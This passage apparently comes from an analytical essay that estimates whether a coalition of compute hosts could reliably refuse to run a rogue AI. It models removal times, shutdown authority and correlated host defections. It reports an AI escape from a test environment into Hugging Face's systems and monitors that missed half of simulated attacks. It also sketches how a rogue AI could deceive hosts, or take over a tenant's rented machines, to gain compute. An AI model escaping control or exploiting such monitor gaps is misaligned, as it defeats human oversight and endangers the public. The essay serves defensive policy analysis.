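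How hard it is to find the machines depends on where the AI runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that investigators could trace a rogue AI through its internet address, and that shutdown would be fairly simple if it has spread to only a few data centres. If copies run on personal computers or on a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be effectively impossible. The paper also reports that tracking chip shipments from manufacturers faces no technological obstacle, but that chips that can securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes.

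One real case gives a rough idea of how long removal takes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), an article on the congressman's website, says the models were loose on the internet for four days. An average removal time of four days would put the chance of an active defector in the running example at 2.3 per cent. But OpenAI was running the test itself and had the authority to stop its own models. A hosting company that believed it was serving an ordinary business would start with much less information.

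OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a monitoring system that reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be automatic.

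If removal took thirty minutes in total, the risk in the example would be negligible, at roughly one in 8,000. But the thirty minutes start only when the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic, another AI company, tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which are now patched.

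The results show why the response time after an alarm is a poor estimate of the removal time, although they don't show how often a monitor would miss an AI in practice, because these attacks were designed for the test. Suppose hosts' monitors stopped half of all defections within half an hour and missed the other half, which then ran for a month. The average removal time would be about two weeks, and the chance that a defector was active would be 8 per cent, which is still half the 16 per cent chance if every defection ran for a month.

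Most hosts could not copy OpenAI's system. A company that rents out whole machines doesn't normally read the reasoning its customers' AI software produces, and many customers would object if it tried.

### Who could order a shutdown

Once investigators have found the host, the quickest solution is for the host to switch off the AI. An unwitting host probably would, but a willing one would refuse and a coerced one might be afraid to comply, so someone else would need the power to switch it off.

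In the United States that power is doubtful. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that if the government concluded that an AI had escaped, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut its electricity. Unless the companies involved acted voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. According to the paper, a power cut is best suited to a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that the authorities have already identified, which is very close to the running example. The legal delay would therefore apply even when the machines were easy to find.

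Several proposals from 2026 would give someone clearer authority, but mostly over AI developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In a catastrophic emergency, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, according to *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch mainly with developers. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and that any such bill could take months to become law. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that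 month asking for recommendations on emergency shutoffs.

A developer's switch would help if the rogue AI were still on the developer's own machines. It would do little about a copy that had moved to a rented server elsewhere, which is the case a withholding coalition is meant to handle. Colgan and colleagues argue more broadly that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision.

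RAND's exercises suggest that the decision itself could also take time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour scenario run with four groups, beginning in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former American officials. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

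The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. An attack by China would have called for military preparations, while an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they did not think the government could do both. They thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they thought the government would be poor at shutting down the affected machines, and said it had no plan ready for finding and disconnecting them.

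The designers chose the one-week gap between the two halves, so the exercise does not measure how long attribution takes. The scenario was also far worse than one AI in one data centre. Gruetzemacher would put that smaller case in his mildest class of incident because the response need not go beyond a single facility. The more useful finding for the removal time is that officials might hesitate to act against a host until they knew that an AI was causing the trouble.

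### Switching it off

A court order to the electricity company might not be enough to shut down a data centre. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Such an order might be even less effective against hosts that generate their own electricity all the time, as Crusoe does in Texas.

Cutting the network connection might work faster than cutting the power. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* describes similar guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends preparing emergency controls that may need to restrict an agent's network access and break its link to the machines that run its model, because stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. Some commercial products have begun to offer parts of this. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an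 agent needs, according to Axios, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions Sentry, a hardware-level system from Nvidia for quarantining agents that leave their permitted area. Both would help a company control its own agents, but a host willing to serve a rogue AI could leave them switched off.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more ambitious proposal for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a defecting host remotely, however determined it was to carry on. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against attack, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into every advanced chip. Even then, hosts could keep using older chips that don't need a licence.

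Governments would have few good options if they could not find or reach the host. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and ordinary buildings would still shield much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

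Shutting down the internet would avoid that danger but might not stop the AI. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If they all switched off their servers, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer also discusses releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power, which he considers speculative. He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable.

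His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he notes would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify a specific target. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread around the world, and is less relevant to how quickly the authorities could stop a single known host in a country that wanted to help.

Some hosts will be in countries that do not want to help. Players in all four RAND exercises thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital and wanted a channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Where a government refuses to act against a host, a defector may never be removed, and the chance of an active defector grows each year, as it did in the model without removal. Suppose 40 of the 209 hosts were in such countries, each with the same 1 per cent yearly rate. The chance that at least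 one of them was serving the AI would be 33 per cent after one year and 70 per cent after three, even if authorities everywhere else stopped every defector at once.

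## Add correlation between suppliers

Some of those 40 hosts would be under the same government, which could order them all to serve the AI. The calculation, like every earlier one for the 209 hosts, multiplied the hosts' separate chances of refusing, which assumes that their decisions are independent. If hosts respond to the same events or to one another, the number of hosts and the value of p alone don't determine the risk.

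### The limits without any assumption

However suppliers are linked, the chance of at least one defector lies between the largest single p and the sum of all the separate probabilities, capped at 1:

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

For 209 hosts at 1 per cent each, the sum is 2.09, so the limits on the chance of at least one defector are 1 per cent and 100 per cent, and both can occur. If the hosts always acted alike, the chance would be 1 per cent. Suppose instead that exactly two hosts defected in 91 per cent of years and exactly three in the other 9 per cent, with every host equally likely to be among them. Each host would still have a p of 1 per cent, but there would be a defector every year.

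To choose a figure between these limits, the model needs a measure of how strongly suppliers are linked. For two suppliers with the same p, the *pairwise correlation* is

ρ = (P(both defect) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation between two hosts, ρ, is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act alike. In the example where somebody always defects, ρ is about −0.005. With 209 hosts, a negative correlation too small to notice between any two of them can therefore raise the chance that at least one defects from 88 per cent to 100 per cent.

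### What lenders pay for the first default

The closest existing practice comes from credit markets. A *first-to-default* contract insures its buyer against the first default in a group of borrowers. GlobalCapital's *First-To-Default Baskets* explains that the seller covers the loss on that borrower's debt, and the contract then ends. The seller has to estimate the chance of at least one default, just as we have to estimate the chance of at least one defector.

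For two borrowers, A and B, GlobalCapital's *'Worst of' Default Swaps* starts from

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Positive correlation makes a joint default more likely, which increases the last term and lowers the price. A seller who ignores it can charge far too much. If the two borrowers could never both default, the contract would cost as much as insuring each separately, which corresponds to the upper limit above. According to the article, negative correlation is very unlikely in real markets, and the effect of correlation grows with the number of borrowers.

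Other contracts pay on the second, third or a later default. According to *Nth to default swaps and notes*, they typically cover three to five borrowers, so even the people who trade this risk rarely deal with anywhere near 209. Traders can also check a model against market prices, which don't exist here because nobody trades insurance against a hosting company serving a rogue AI.

### A common event

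Reliability engineers distinguish failures that affect one component alone from those with a *common cause*, such as a flood that stops every pump in a building. In the simplest model, a common cause disables the whole group. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) puts it at around 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher where components share their design, surroundings or maintenance.

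Suppose the beta factor for hosts were 10 per cent. Each host's 1 per cent chance of defecting would then consist of a chance q of about 0.9 per cent that it defects on its own, and a chance c of 0.1 per cent that some event makes all 209 defect. Everyone refuses only if the event doesn't happen and no host defects on its own, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The result is 85 per cent, compared with 88 per cent under independence. The common event barely changes the result because nine-tenths of each host's risk is still independent of the others. But the chance that all the hosts defect together rises from practically zero to one in a thousand.

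Assuming that an event affects every host is extreme. Engineers can instead estimate what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. They call these fractions *alpha factors*. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers usually know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about these fractions. For hosts, we don't know the total rate or the fractions.

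### A shared but unknown p

In the *beta-binomial* model, all hosts have the same p in a given year, but p varies from year to year, perhaps because some rogue AIs are better liars than others. Once p is fixed, the hosts defect independently.

A *beta distribution*, which has two parameters a and b, describes how likely each value of p is. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give its mean and the correlation it produces:

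mean p = a / (a + b), ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1).

If we keep the mean at 1 per cent and set ρ to 0.1, then a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. The value of ρ, like that of p, is illustrative. The resulting distribution is very lopsided, with p below 0.1 per cent in about 68 per cent of years but above 10 per cent in 2 to 3 per cent of years.

Averaging over all the values of p gives

P(no defector) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

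The chance that none of the 209 hosts defects is 74.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one defector is 25.3 per cent, down from 88 per cent without correlation.

Each fraction in the product is the chance that one more host refuses, given that all the earlier ones did. The first host has an 8.91/9, or 99 per cent, chance of refusing. Its refusal is slight evidence that p is low this year, which makes the second host a little more likely to refuse. After 100 refusals, the next host has only a 0.08 per cent chance of defecting. If the first host defects instead, the second host's chance of defecting rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 209 correlated hosts defects is only as high as it would be for 29 independent ones.

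### A hidden common factor

Banks use a third model to estimate how many loans will fail together. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan is due. The assets' value depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and partly on chance events that affect only that borrower.

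For hosts, we can replace the value of assets with a score Xᵢ for how well host i resists the AI:

Xᵢ = √r · Y + √(1 − r) · Zᵢ.

Here Y is the common factor, Zᵢ belongs to host i alone, and r is the share of the variation that comes from the common factor. Y and every Zᵢ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The host defects if its score falls below a threshold that gives it an overall chance of p. Once Y is known, its chance is

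p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √r · Y) / √(1 − r) ),

where N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x, and N⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

One of the cases Vasicek tabulates has p at 1 per cent and r at 0.4. In that case, a host has a 0.13 per cent chance of defecting when Y is at its average of zero. If Y is two standard deviations below average, the chance rises to 8.5 per cent, and about 18 of the 209 hosts defect. For a very large loan portfolio with the same p and r, Vasicek's figures imply that more than 31 per cent of borrowers default in the worst year in a thousand.

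r is much larger than ρ, the correlation between defaults. Vasicek gives a standard deviation of 2.77 per cent for the share of loans that default, which implies a ρ of about 0.08. A ρ of 0.1, used for comparison with the other models, requires an r of about 0.46 and gives a 34 per cent chance of at least one defector.

A single factor is a drastic simplification, but it may introduce less error than expected. Vasicek compared his formula with a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans that used fourteen common factors, and the formula matched the chance of large losses reasonably well. However, the simulation took the correlations between borrowers as given, and we don't know the correlations between hosts.

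### One defector or many

The table compares the models. Each host has an average p of 1 per cent in every row, and ρ is about 0.1 in all but the first.

| Model | At least 1 defector | At least 5 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hosts | 88% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| Common event | 85% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Hidden common factor | 34% | 11% | 2% |
| Shared but unknown p | 25% | 11% | 3% |

Even if we knew p and ρ exactly, the chance of at least one defector could be from 25 to 85 per cent, depending on how the correlation arises. In the common-event model, most defections still have separate causes, whereas in the last two models the same influence raises or lowers every host's chance of defecting.

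The same problem arises in engineering and lending. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of simultaneous failure, giving each the same dependence between any two components. In systems of 30 components with strong dependence, the first failure involved an average of about two components in one model and 15 in another. Vrins, writing in the Journal of Credit Risk, similarly found that models fitted to the same chance of a first default could give very different chances that the last borrower would default.

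The table also shows the same reversal as the three-host example. In the beta-binomial model, correlation cuts the chance of at least one defector from 88 to 25 per cent but raises the chance of twenty or more from less than one in a trillion to about 3 per cent. The average number of defectors per year is 2.09 in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer years, so a year with any defectors has 8.3 on average instead of 2.4. The authorities would then have to find and stop several hosts at once, which would probably lengthen the removal times.

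The effect depends on the strength of the correlation, as the beta-binomial model shows.

| Pairwise correlation ρ | At least 1 defector | At least 5 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 68% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 11% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A correlation of just 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in data, lowers the first column by 20 percentage points. The other columns rise and then fall as correlation increases, because very strong correlation concentrates defections in so few years that even large groups of defectors become rare.

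At a correlation of 0.1, four or more defectors are slightly less likely than under independence (13 per cent compared with 16 per cent), but five or more are almost twice as likely. Correlation therefore helps the coalition if four or fewer defectors are enough to defeat the refusal, and harms it if five or more are needed.

This doesn't mean that a coalition facing a one-defector threshold should make its members more alike, because the comparison keeps p fixed and most practical measures would change it. If every host adopted the same good identity check, for example, the main benefit would be a lower p. The correlation would affect how many hosts failed together when somebody got past the check.

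### When we simply don't know p

The beta-binomial model can also describe a case where p is fixed but unknown. Suppose we think p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, so the average is still 1 per cent. With 209 hosts, the chance of at least one defector is 19 per cent at the lower value and 98 per cent at the higher one, so our overall estimate is the average of the two, about 59 per cent.

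No host influences another here, and no common event affects them. But if one host defected, we would suspect the higher value and raise our estimate for all the others. The hosts are therefore not independent by the definition used so far, which depends on whether learning of one defection would change our estimate of another, although the pairwise correlation is only about 0.008.

The calculation for a single year is the same whether p varies or is fixed but unknown, but the results differ over several years. If p took one of the two values at random each year, the chance of at least one defector in five years would be 99 per cent. If p kept the same value throughout, that chance would be 82 per cent, because there would be an even chance that the hosts were reliable in all five years.

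The remedies also differ. Research into how hosts behave could show which value of p is right, though it would not make any host more reliable. If the hosts really do depend on a common influence, there would still be years in which many defect together, even if we understood that influence completely.

The standard bank model allows for only one of these problems. Kupiec notes in *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* that the model treats each borrower's overall chance of default as fixed and known. Lenders can at least estimate that chance from records of past defaults. For hosts we are uncertain about both p and the correlation, but the effects of the two uncertainties don't simply add up. If we keep ρ at 0.1 and give the average p an even chance of being 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the beta-binomial result falls only from 25 to 23 per cent.

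### What would move hosts together or apart

The most important common factor may be the rogue AI's ability. An AI that could forge documents convincingly or find new security flaws would raise the chance of unwitting and compromised defection at nearly every host, while an incompetent one would lower it everywhere. Nobody knows in advance how capable an escaped AI would be, so this factor adds uncertainty about p as well as a real dependence between hosts.

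State orders would correlate the decisions of hosts in the same country. Suppose each of the 48 countries in viabandwidth's directory made one decision for all its hosts, with a 1 per cent chance of ordering them to serve the AI. Each host's p would still be 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one defector would be 38 per cent instead of 88 per cent. A single order in a country with many hosts could produce dozens of defectors. Governments might also influence one another, since a state that expected a rival to use the AI would have a reason to do the same.

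Shared software matters mainly for compromised and unwitting hosts. More than half of the operators in the same directory list Nvidia's H100, so a flaw in the software that runs those chips could give the AI access to many operators at once. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* distinguishes *idiosyncratic* risks, such as an internal error at one company, from *systematic* risks, which affect many policyholders together. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* is closer to the problem of hosts because it estimates the correlation within a firm separately from the correlation between firms, fitting both a beta-binomial and a hidden-factor model to data on network attacks. That separation matters here because a flaw that exposes every machine at one host would still count as a single defection in the running example.

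Shared information could make hosts' failures positively or negatively correlated. If hosts relied on the same list of trusted customers, a false name on it would deceive them all. But if a host discovered the deception and warned the others, one failure would make further ones less likely. The correlation is also negative when a rogue AI stops looking once it has found a host. One host's defection may change what other hosts would gain from serving the AI.

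The beta-binomial model cannot represent negative correlation between suppliers. Hisakado and colleagues show that correlation is never negative in a model that averages over different values of p, because variation in p can only make suppliers more alike. Vasicek's model has the same limitation because its single factor pushes every supplier in the same direction. A model with negative correlation would have to describe directly how one supplier's defection affects the next.

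### Why ordinary failures are a poor guide

Correlation between hosts' past failures, such as power cuts, software faults and bankruptcies, can differ from correlation between their decisions about serving a rogue AI. Past failures would reveal some real links, since hosts in the same building lose power together and hosts with the same lender may fail together. But two hosts that share a power station might have different owners and identity checks, so their outages would be highly correlated even if their decisions about a rogue AI were not.

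Ordinary failures also happen without anyone trying to cause them. A flood may happen to expose a weakness that most pumps share, but a rogue AI that wanted many hosts might search for a shared weakness. If it wanted only one host and feared detection, it might approach them one at a time with a different story for each. The correlation would therefore depend on the AI's strategy, which could change as soon as the hosts changed their defences.

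Rare events are hard to model even for lenders, who have market prices to work from. In *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado derived the pattern of defaults implied by the prices of contracts on iTraxx-CJ, a credit index. They compared it with several popular models, including the hidden-factor and beta-binomial ones, and found that its correlation structure was irregular and different from theirs. Hosts have no such prices, so there is little reason to trust the exact shape of either model for them.

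A record with no defectors would not help much either. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011), which deals with groups of borrowers that have seldom defaulted, calls independence between them an unrealistic assumption. Dropping that assumption for hosts makes a year without defectors much weaker evidence that p is low. If 209 independent hosts each had a p of 1 per cent, only 12 per cent of years would pass without a defector, so one such year would be fair evidence that p was lower. In the beta-binomial case, 75 per cent of years would pass without one.

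With so little data, an analyst might make a cautious assumption about correlation, but which assumption is cautious depends on the threshold. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, groups components that share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because they have a high potential to fail together. It also acknowledges that uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate that potential. For backup pumps, this overstates the risk, since the plant is in danger only if all of them fail. But if a single defector can defeat a withholding coalition, assuming too much correlation would understate the risk. The independent model's 88 per cent would then be a more cautious estimate than the correlated model's 25 per cent, though the true figure could be even higher if there is negative correlation.

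## Set the threshold at which refusal fails

The 88 and 25 per cent figures are the chances that at least one host runs the rogue AI. They are also the chances that the refusal fails, but only if one host is enough to defeat it. The *defeat threshold* is the point at which the refusal no longer achieves its purpose, which can be a number of defectors, k, or an amount of computing capacity, K.

### At least k defectors

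If n independent hosts each defect with probability p, the chance that exactly j of them defect is

P(exactly j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j).

C(n, j) is the number of different groups of j hosts that one can pick from n. Among 209 hosts there are 209 groups of one and 21,736 groups of two. The refusal holds as long as fewer than k hosts defect, so

P(at least k) = 1 − P(exactly 0) − P(exactly 1) − … − P(exactly k − 1).

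In the running example, when p is 1 per cent, the chance that no host defects in a given year is 12 per cent and the chance that exactly one does is 26 per cent, so the chance that two or more do is 62 per cent. The table also covers other thresholds and two other illustrative values of p.

| Defectors needed (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 62% | 92% |
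| 3 | 0.1% | 35% | 79% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 6% | 41% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 0.006% | 1% |

A higher threshold makes the answer more sensitive to p. Doubling p from 1 to 2 per cent barely changes the already high chance of at least one defector, but it makes five or more almost seven times as likely. A coalition that could tolerate four defectors would look fairly safe at 1 per cent and quite unsafe at 2, and nobody can estimate p precisely enough to distinguish between the two.

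The table counts everyone who defects during the year, even if the authorities stop one host before the next begins. If the AI needs several hosts at once, their service must overlap. If removal takes one month on average, the chance that at least one host is active at a given moment is 16 per cent. The chance that at least two are active is 1.4 per cent, although two would overlap at some point in about one year in four. The chance for five is about one in a million. Quick removal therefore helps far more when the AI needs many hosts than when it needs one.

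Counting hosts has an obvious weakness, which is that a company with a few racks of chips counts as much as Google.

### Who owns the computing

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast on paper counts as two. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are *hyperscalers*, the largest data-centre companies. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

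According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, 25 per cent of the total, and Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. No newer breakdown of ownership appears to be available.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Subtracting the shares held by the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies leaves about 24 per cent, or 4.8 million. If we count the five hyperscalers among the running example's 209 hosts and divide the 4.8 million equally among the other 204, each gets about 24,000.

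This is a rough fit because Meta has no cloud business, and the 4.8 million includes chips smuggled into China and chips owned by companies that rent nothing out. The remainder is also the least certain part of the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction in April that removed about a million H100-equivalents from the category of other owners. That was only 5 per cent of the world total, but about a fifth of the small hosts' total in the example.

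Not all of these chips were running, either, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates operational capacity at 16 million if chips start running one quarter after sale, and 12 million if they take two quarters.

### Count capacity instead of hosts

Let cᵢ be the capacity of host i, and let Dᵢ be 1 if it defects and 0 if it refuses. The refusal fails if

c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + cₙDₙ ≥ K.

The binomial formula no longer applies directly, because it matters which hosts defect. But the calculation can go through the hosts one at a time. Let Fᵢ(x) be the chance that the first i hosts together supply exactly x. Host i either refuses, which leaves the total where it was, or defects and adds cᵢ:

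Fᵢ(x) = (1 − pᵢ) × Fᵢ₋₁(x) + pᵢ × Fᵢ₋₁(x − cᵢ).

After the last host, the chance that the refusal fails is the sum of the chances of all totals of K or more. The example has only two groups, so applying the binomial formula to each and combining the results is enough. The table keeps p at 1 per cent for every host and assumes for now that a defector hands over all its capacity.

| Capacity needed (K) | Small hosts needed | Chance that small hosts alone reach K | Chance that hyperscalers alone reach K | Total |
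|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 87% | 4.9% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 1 million | 43 | practically 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 million | More than exist | 0% | about 1% | about 1% |

At a threshold of 10,000, the result is the same as for "at least one", because any host is big enough. At a million, either one large hyperscaler or 43 small hosts would have to defect. The risk is then the chance that at least one of five companies defects, 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, and the other 204 add almost nothing to it. Even if each small host's p were 10 per cent, the chance that 43 of them would defect independently would be about two in a million. With p back at 1 per cent and correlation as strong as in the earlier beta-binomial example, that chance would be higher, but still only about half a per cent.

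At a threshold of 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could reach it alone, but the other four suppliers would need to combine. Oracle, the smallest of the five, may fall short even at a million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that it bought just over 500,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Without Oracle, the chance that at least one supplier would serve a rogue AI at the one-million threshold would be 3.9 per cent.

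The result at the 100,000 threshold depends on details that nobody knows well. If only 16 million H100-equivalents were running, the average small host would have about 19,000. The AI would then need six small hosts instead of five, and the total chance would fall from 10 to 7 per cent.

The example also leaves out the Chinese companies. Together they have about a million H100-equivalents, so a single government order to serve the AI could give it as much compute as 43 average small hosts would.

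### Uneven sizes

The 204 smaller hosts vary widely in size. CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips it had not yet installed, and xAI had about 550,000. Epoch AI also reports that CoreWeave cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 averaged fewer than 57,000 each. The 125 hosts that SemiAnalysis did not rate are probably much smaller still.

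A second version of the example reflects this. Suppose CoreWeave has 850,000 H100-equivalents, xAI 550,000, the next 15 hosts 50,000 each, another 62 hosts 20,000 each, and the last 125 hosts 2,000 each. The figures for the last three groups are illustrative. All these holdings together leave about 1.2 million of the 4.8 million for owners that are not hosts, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 for its own training.

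| Capacity needed (K) | Equal small hosts | Uneven small hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 million | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 million | about 1% | about 1% |

Uneven sizes matter most at the low threshold of 10,000. Although the average host in this version has 24,000, more than half could not supply 10,000 alone, so their defections matter only if several happen together. At a threshold of 2,000 or below, every host is big enough on its own and the chance returns to 88 per cent.

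The total risk at 100,000 is similar in both versions, but its sources differ. In the equal version, more than half of it comes from groups of small hosts. In the uneven version, most of it comes from seven companies that could each reach 100,000 alone: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. An authority concerned with that threshold would learn more from inspecting those seven than from inspecting the other 202.

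### How much a defector could hand over

A host may not be able to divert all the chips it owns. If it can divert only a fraction f of its capacity, its contribution is f × cᵢ. When f is the same for every host, lowering it has the same effect as raising the threshold, so needing 10,000 chips when hosts can divert a tenth of their capacity is equivalent to needing 100,000 when they can divert all of it. In the uneven example, the chance would then fall from 57 to 8 per cent. For a threshold of a million, it would fall from 4.9 per cent to less than one in 100,000, because at least three hyperscalers would have to defect together.

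There is no estimate of f, but market data suggest its rough limits. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business and the rest supports its own research and products. A customer could therefore rent at most about half of it unless Google cut back its own work. Little of the rented half is likely to be idle. The price of GPU time rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. When Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave against the company's revenue, it assumed that customers were using 80 per cent of the chips. If the other 20 per cent were free, CoreWeave could give a rogue AI about 156,000 H100-equivalents before it had to take chips from customers, who would complain.

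However, f can be large. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. This single contract gave one customer control of more than half of the compute xAI had owned at the end of 2025. But Anthropic was a well-known company paying up to $15 billion a year, and a rogue AI with a front company would struggle to match its reputation or its money.

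Cost is an obstacle to deceiving hosts on a large scale. Measured AI put the rental price of an H100 at $2.65 an hour in May 2026. At that price, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs about $232 million, and renting 100,000 costs $2.3 billion. Renting a hundred costs $2.3 million, which many small businesses could afford. A willing host could waive the fee, and a rogue AI would pay nothing to a host it had compromised, but the theft of 100,000 chips' worth of computing would be hard to miss.

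One value of p per host is not quite enough, because a host's chance of supplying a rogue AI depends on the amount of compute. A hyperscaler with many customers might well be among the hosts most likely to run a rogue AI in some small account, but it could still be unlikely to supply a million H100-equivalents, which would probably take a decision by its leadership or a government. The 4.9 per cent estimate uses the same p for small and large amounts, so it probably overstates the risk at a million relative to the risk at 10,000. A better model would give each host a separate probability for each amount it might supply.

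A rogue AI could also get computing power through a large tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips but rent a great many. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its sole or main user. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. An AI that secretly took over OpenAI's rented machines could therefore run at three hosts at once after a single failure, without any of them taking on a new customer.

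A defector can also provide less if the rogue AI is unable to use some of its chips. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents come from its own TPU chips. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same rating can differ in memory and software stability, and that its conversions are most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. If a rogue AI could run only on the kinds of chips Google buys from others, Google alone could supply only about 1 million H100-equivalents. A capable AI might rewrite its software for TPUs, but that would take time.

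### What the refusal is for

The right value of K depends on the coalition's goal, which might be to stop the AI from running, to stop it from growing, or to keep it far behind the AI systems that people control.

The threshold is lowest when the refusal is meant to stop the AI from running at all. To run a model, the chips need enough memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. Almost any GPU cloud could provide that, so k is 1 and the host's capacity doesn't matter. In the running example, the chance that the refusal fails is 88 per cent under independence. It would also fail, without any host defecting, if somebody ran a copy on their own computers.

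Preventing growth is harder to express as an amount of computing. Suppose the AI earns money with the chips it rents, through legitimate work or fraud. If each chip earns more than it costs, the AI can start with very few and use the surplus to rent more. If each chip loses money, even a large allocation will shrink unless somebody subsidises it. The threshold for growth therefore depends partly on profit per chip, and refusal affects it by making computing scarcer and more expensive for the AI.

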